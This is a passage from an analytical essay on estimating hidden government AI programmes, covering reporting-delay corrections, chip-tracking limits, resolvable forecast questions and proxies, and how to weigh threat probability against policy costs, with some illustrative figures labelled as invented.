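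*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a simple method called the chain ladder. The invented figures below illustrate the method for secret AI programmes. They show how many programmes from each year the public had learned about by the end of 2026.

| Programmes begun in | Known by the end of their first year | Second year | Third year |
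|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 | 8 | Not yet |
| 2026 | 6 | Not yet | Not yet |

1. For 2024 and 2025 together, the number known grew from 9 to 15 in the second year, a factor of 1.67.
2. For 2024, it grew from 7 to 8 in the third year, a factor of 1.14.
3. Applying the later factor to 2025 gives 8 × 1.14, or about 9 programmes.
4. Applying both factors to 2026 gives 6 × 1.67 × 1.14, or about 11.

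The uncorrected totals appear to fall (8, 8 and 6), but the corrected totals rise (8, 9 and 11). Another way to calculate the correction is to divide the number reported so far by the share that has usually surfaced by that age. In Johnson and colleagues' example, four reported cases are 40% of the eventual total, so the estimate is ten.

Real corrections can be this large. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) made weekly downloads of a database of political violence in Africa. For the week of 17 June 2024, the database listed 445 events at the end of that month and 870 in December. Reports tended to come more slowly from countries with more restrictive politics and media. The researchers warn that nowcasting requires a good understanding of what causes the delays.

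Hacking is a closer parallel to secret programmes, because victims often hide an attack or don't notice it. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, cite a 2014 breach at the hotel company Marriott that became public in 2018, and say that some reports take five to ten years. Their raw counts of American incidents fell after 2016, but the counts corrected for reporting delays rose. When they tested the method against later data, its estimates were too low for some periods and too high for others, partly because the delays kept changing.

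The method would be even less reliable for secret AI, mainly because so few cases are known. Suppose that a tenth of secret programmes surface in their first year and that the public has learned of one. Dividing 1 by 0.1 gives an estimate of ten programmes, but at 95% confidence the true number could be anywhere from one to about fifty. If the public has learned of none, the estimate is zero, although there would be about a 5% chance of none surfacing even if 28 existed.

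Long delays are even harder to handle. Sangari and Dallal note that none of the earlier methods they reviewed can deal with a delay longer than any yet seen. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) leaves out incidents that took more than a year to surface. That may be sensible for data breaches, but GCHQ's encryption method took 24 years to become public. In the invented table, if half of all programmes need more than three years to surface, every total should be twice as high, and a reader couldn't tell this from the table.

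A forecaster could borrow disclosure delays from better-documented secrets, such as spy satellites, but this is risky. When Johnson and colleagues used the delays for all age groups to estimate German COVID-19 cases in children under five, their error score was 2.28 times as high as when they used the children's own delays. Delays can also change without warning. If leak investigations halve the share of programmes that surface in their first year, a forecaster who relies on the old share will estimate only half the true number of programmes.

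In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied incidents involving self-driving cars, which are much better documented than secret military programmes. They had 75 incidents from more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days and no incidents in 57% of months. They judged models alone inadequate and recommended that a panel of experts interpret the data. For secret AI, correcting for reporting delay is mostly useful as a warning that an apparent recent fall in the number of programmes may only reflect late disclosure.

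Chips are easier to track than programmes, because manufacturers know roughly how many they have made. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden computing centre could not hold many more chips than that. This limit is too high to rule out a secret training programme of the size estimated earlier. It also doesn't cover a government that borrows a company's computers, since those chips already have a known owner.

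Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling into China from the cases that investigators have found. Indictments and news reports suggest that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly twice the documented figure, and the top of the range is more than five times that figure. A range this wide is appropriate when so much is hidden, and the range for a similar estimate of secret AI programmes should probably be wider still.

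### Questions that somebody can settle

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if someone settles their questions. Suppose a forecasting site asks whether an American agency will use the break-in agent within two years, and records "no" unless a reliable source confirms that it has. With the original inputs, the agency will certainly be using the agent by then, assuming it deploys it immediately, but the site has a 50% chance of recording "no". Anyone who later uses a set of such answers as a reference class will conclude that military AI projects usually fail.

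The site's question is really about public confirmation and should be worded that way. Classified software is usually obscure, technical and bureaucratic, and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found it much harder to establish that something hadn't happened when the subject had any of these traits.

That paper also reports that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve "no". The Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude fits this pattern. Forecasters should therefore treat an official announcement as weak evidence that a system will be working by the next quarter.

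A badly chosen deadline can also make a forecasting question impossible to settle. *CruxBench* (2026) examined 50 AI-written forecasting questions that nobody could settle. In 18% of them, the event or the data release fell outside the question's time limit. Others depended on figures that nobody had archived or on facts that outsiders couldn't observe.

Even a public event can cause a dispute if the forecast question is loosely worded. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a prediction market on whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April. After the rescue of the F-15E's crew, most traders thought a rescue didn't count, and the price of "yes" fell almost to zero. The service that settles the market's disputes then ruled that the answer was yes. Everyone knew about the rescue, so the low price reflected how traders interpreted the rules.

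For hidden systems, the best questions are about observable proxies, which are public events that become more likely if the hidden capability exists.

| Proxy | A question outsiders could settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Will the Pentagon announce a contract of at least $50 million for agents that investigate break-ins by the end of 2027? | The product may never work |
| Doctrine | Will the Army publish a manual by then that says when an agent may act without approval? | A manual may describe plans or lag behind practice |
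| Deployment | Will a named official say that at least 1,000 staff use such an agent? | A user count doesn't measure performance |
| Migration order | Will the NSA tell operators to stop using a named algorithm ahead of schedule? | The agency may only be cautious |

Orders to move to new encryption algorithms are especially informative because they are expensive to obey. If forecasters had asked in November 2026 whether the NSA would tell operators to speed up that move, its warning of 2 December would have settled the question. Nobody outside government could have settled whether a secret method existed for breaking common encryption. A government can hide how an attack works more easily than it can hide an order to thousands of organisations to defend against it.

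Contracts are easier to find but less informative. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese army published over three years. It argues that the army benefits from American chips and from models that Chinese companies trained on them. Like other contracts, the documents don't show how well the purchases work.

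A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to connect a proxy with the hidden capability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the break-in agent will exist in a year. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the Pentagon will have announced a suitable contract by then, and if it doesn't, a 15% chance. The overall chance of an announcement is then 30% + 7.5% = 37.5%, a forecast that outsiders can score. The chance that the agent exists rises to 80% if the contract is announced and falls to 32% if it isn't. Several proxies together give a better estimate, provided they don't all come from the same source.

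### Secret programmes in published AI forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed AI forecast, places most of the secrecy inside a company. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds systems that outperform people. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its newest model, and only a small group inside the company, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what the model can do.

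In the scenario, the Pentagon is mainly a customer of OpenBrain. It quietly buys more from the company in late 2026, but bureaucracy slows its use of the technology. No secret government laboratory is ahead of OpenBrain. China instead merges its leading researchers into one state-backed project with a giant computing centre beside a nuclear power station.

For general models, this agrees well with the American evidence so far. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, nine months before OpenBrain makes the same choice in the scenario, and the NSA got access through the company. But Anthropic announced that Mythos existed, so the public knew more than it does in the scenario. The scenario also barely covers small government programmes in narrow fields, so it isn't evidence that none of them is ahead.

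In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a company first having a frontier capability and announcing it. He expects this gap to lengthen because companies will fear public backlash, faster competition and government interference. He used to work at OpenAI, so his guess is informed, but it is only one person's and he doesn't say how he reached it.

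If he is right, classified general models could be further behind the commercial frontier than the 1 to 12 months estimated earlier. With three to nine months of private testing and the same approval time, the lag would be about 3 to 15 months. Early government access would shorten it.

The same delay affects how people judge forecasts. *AI 2027* dates a breakthrough in automated programming to March 2027, but that is when OpenBrain has the system internally. With a nine-month delay, such a forecast could come true on time and still look wrong until December 2027. (The group has since moved its typical estimate for this breakthrough later.)

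Kokotajlo also points out that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Forecasters therefore have to specify who will find out. Chinese intelligence may have known for nine years about a programme that the American public learns of after ten, so how long the public takes to learn of a programme is a poor guide to how long a government can keep it secret from rivals.

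### Planning for the worst hidden case

Three writers connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, want governments to assume that dangerous AI breakthroughs may already exist. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that the absence of public disclosures "should not provide comfort", since any country with such a breakthrough would hide it. They want the United States to use AI on a large scale to search for new threats, because otherwise it can't know what its rivals might find.

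They support this with examples of how badly past trends predicted AI's effects. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years. They also argue that searching has become very cheap. A team of half a dozen experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars.

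In November 2025 the paper named number theory for codebreaking as a likely field for such searches, and about a year later Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography. That supports the paper's claim that AI can produce sudden breakthroughs in security. It is weaker support for worrying about hidden foreign programmes, because the discoveries came from American companies and AlphaFold was not a state secret either. The paper also recommends a larger role for the national laboratories, including the one its writers are connected with, which gives them an interest in the conclusion.

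The opposing worry is threat inflation, or exaggerating a danger in a way that justifies more weapons or weaker rules. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that companies and some AI safety groups use a "purported" arms race with China to excuse lower safety standards for military AI. They think this could harm the United States even in a real contest, because unreliable systems would give China more weaknesses to exploit.

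Earlier doubts about what AI can do look much weaker now, but a very capable model can still be too unreliable to help choose targets. Excellent Chinese systems would not make an untested American one any safer.

Exaggeration can also provoke rivals. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might attack to keep the United States from gaining an overwhelming advantage through AI, even if no such advantage is technically possible. They cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. On this view, hinting at capabilities that don't exist, as Mahnken recommends, could be dangerous. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what America can do, because modest reassurance may be enough to dissuade them from attacking.

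False alarms also waste money and attention. Scientific American describes a Chinese claim about quantum codebreaking that some experts doubted, and says that such fears push the United States to "chase scientific shadows". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has started a programme called SciFy to assess whether scientific claims are feasible. Checking a claim costs far less than matching a weapon that doesn't exist, and it appeals to both sides of this dispute. But it works best when a rival has published something to check, and it can't be applied to a well-kept secret.

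### Keeping the costs out of the probability

Much of the disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. The answer should affect what a government does, but not how likely it thinks the threat is to exist. Khlaaf and West make a similar distinction, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should then decide how much of it to accept.

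Suppose a rival may have a secret way to break a widely used cipher, and the government has three options. The costs are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

- Doing nothing costs 100 if the threat is real.
- Replacing the cipher costs 2, and reduces the loss from a real threat to 20.
- Building a similar weapon to deter the rival costs 10 and reduces the loss to 10. If the threat is imaginary, it starts an arms race that costs another 40.

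The expected cost of each option depends on the probability that the threat is real.

| Option | Threat 1% likely | 5% likely | 50% likely | 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 50 | 99 |
| Replace the cipher | 2.2 | 3 | 12 | 21.8 |
| Build a weapon | 49.7 | 48.5 | 35 | 20.3 |

Replacing the cipher is the cheapest option if the probability of the threat is anywhere between 2.5% and 96%. The government can therefore justify acting on a threat that is only 5% likely without pretending that it is probable. It also doesn't need a precise estimate, since an analyst who puts the probability at 10% and another who puts it at 60% should both recommend replacing the cipher.

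Suppose an analyst believes the chance is 5% but reports 99% to be on the safe side. Building the weapon then looks like the better choice, although at 5% it costs sixteen times as much as replacing the cipher. Smaller exaggerations can compound. If three officials in turn each double a 5% estimate out of caution, the minister reads 40% and may add another margin. Before 1961, inflated estimates of Soviet missiles strengthened the case for building more American ones.

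Fear of an arms race can instead push the estimate too low. If an analyst reports 1% instead of 5% to avoid encouraging hawks, doing nothing looks like the best option and a vulnerable cipher stays in use.
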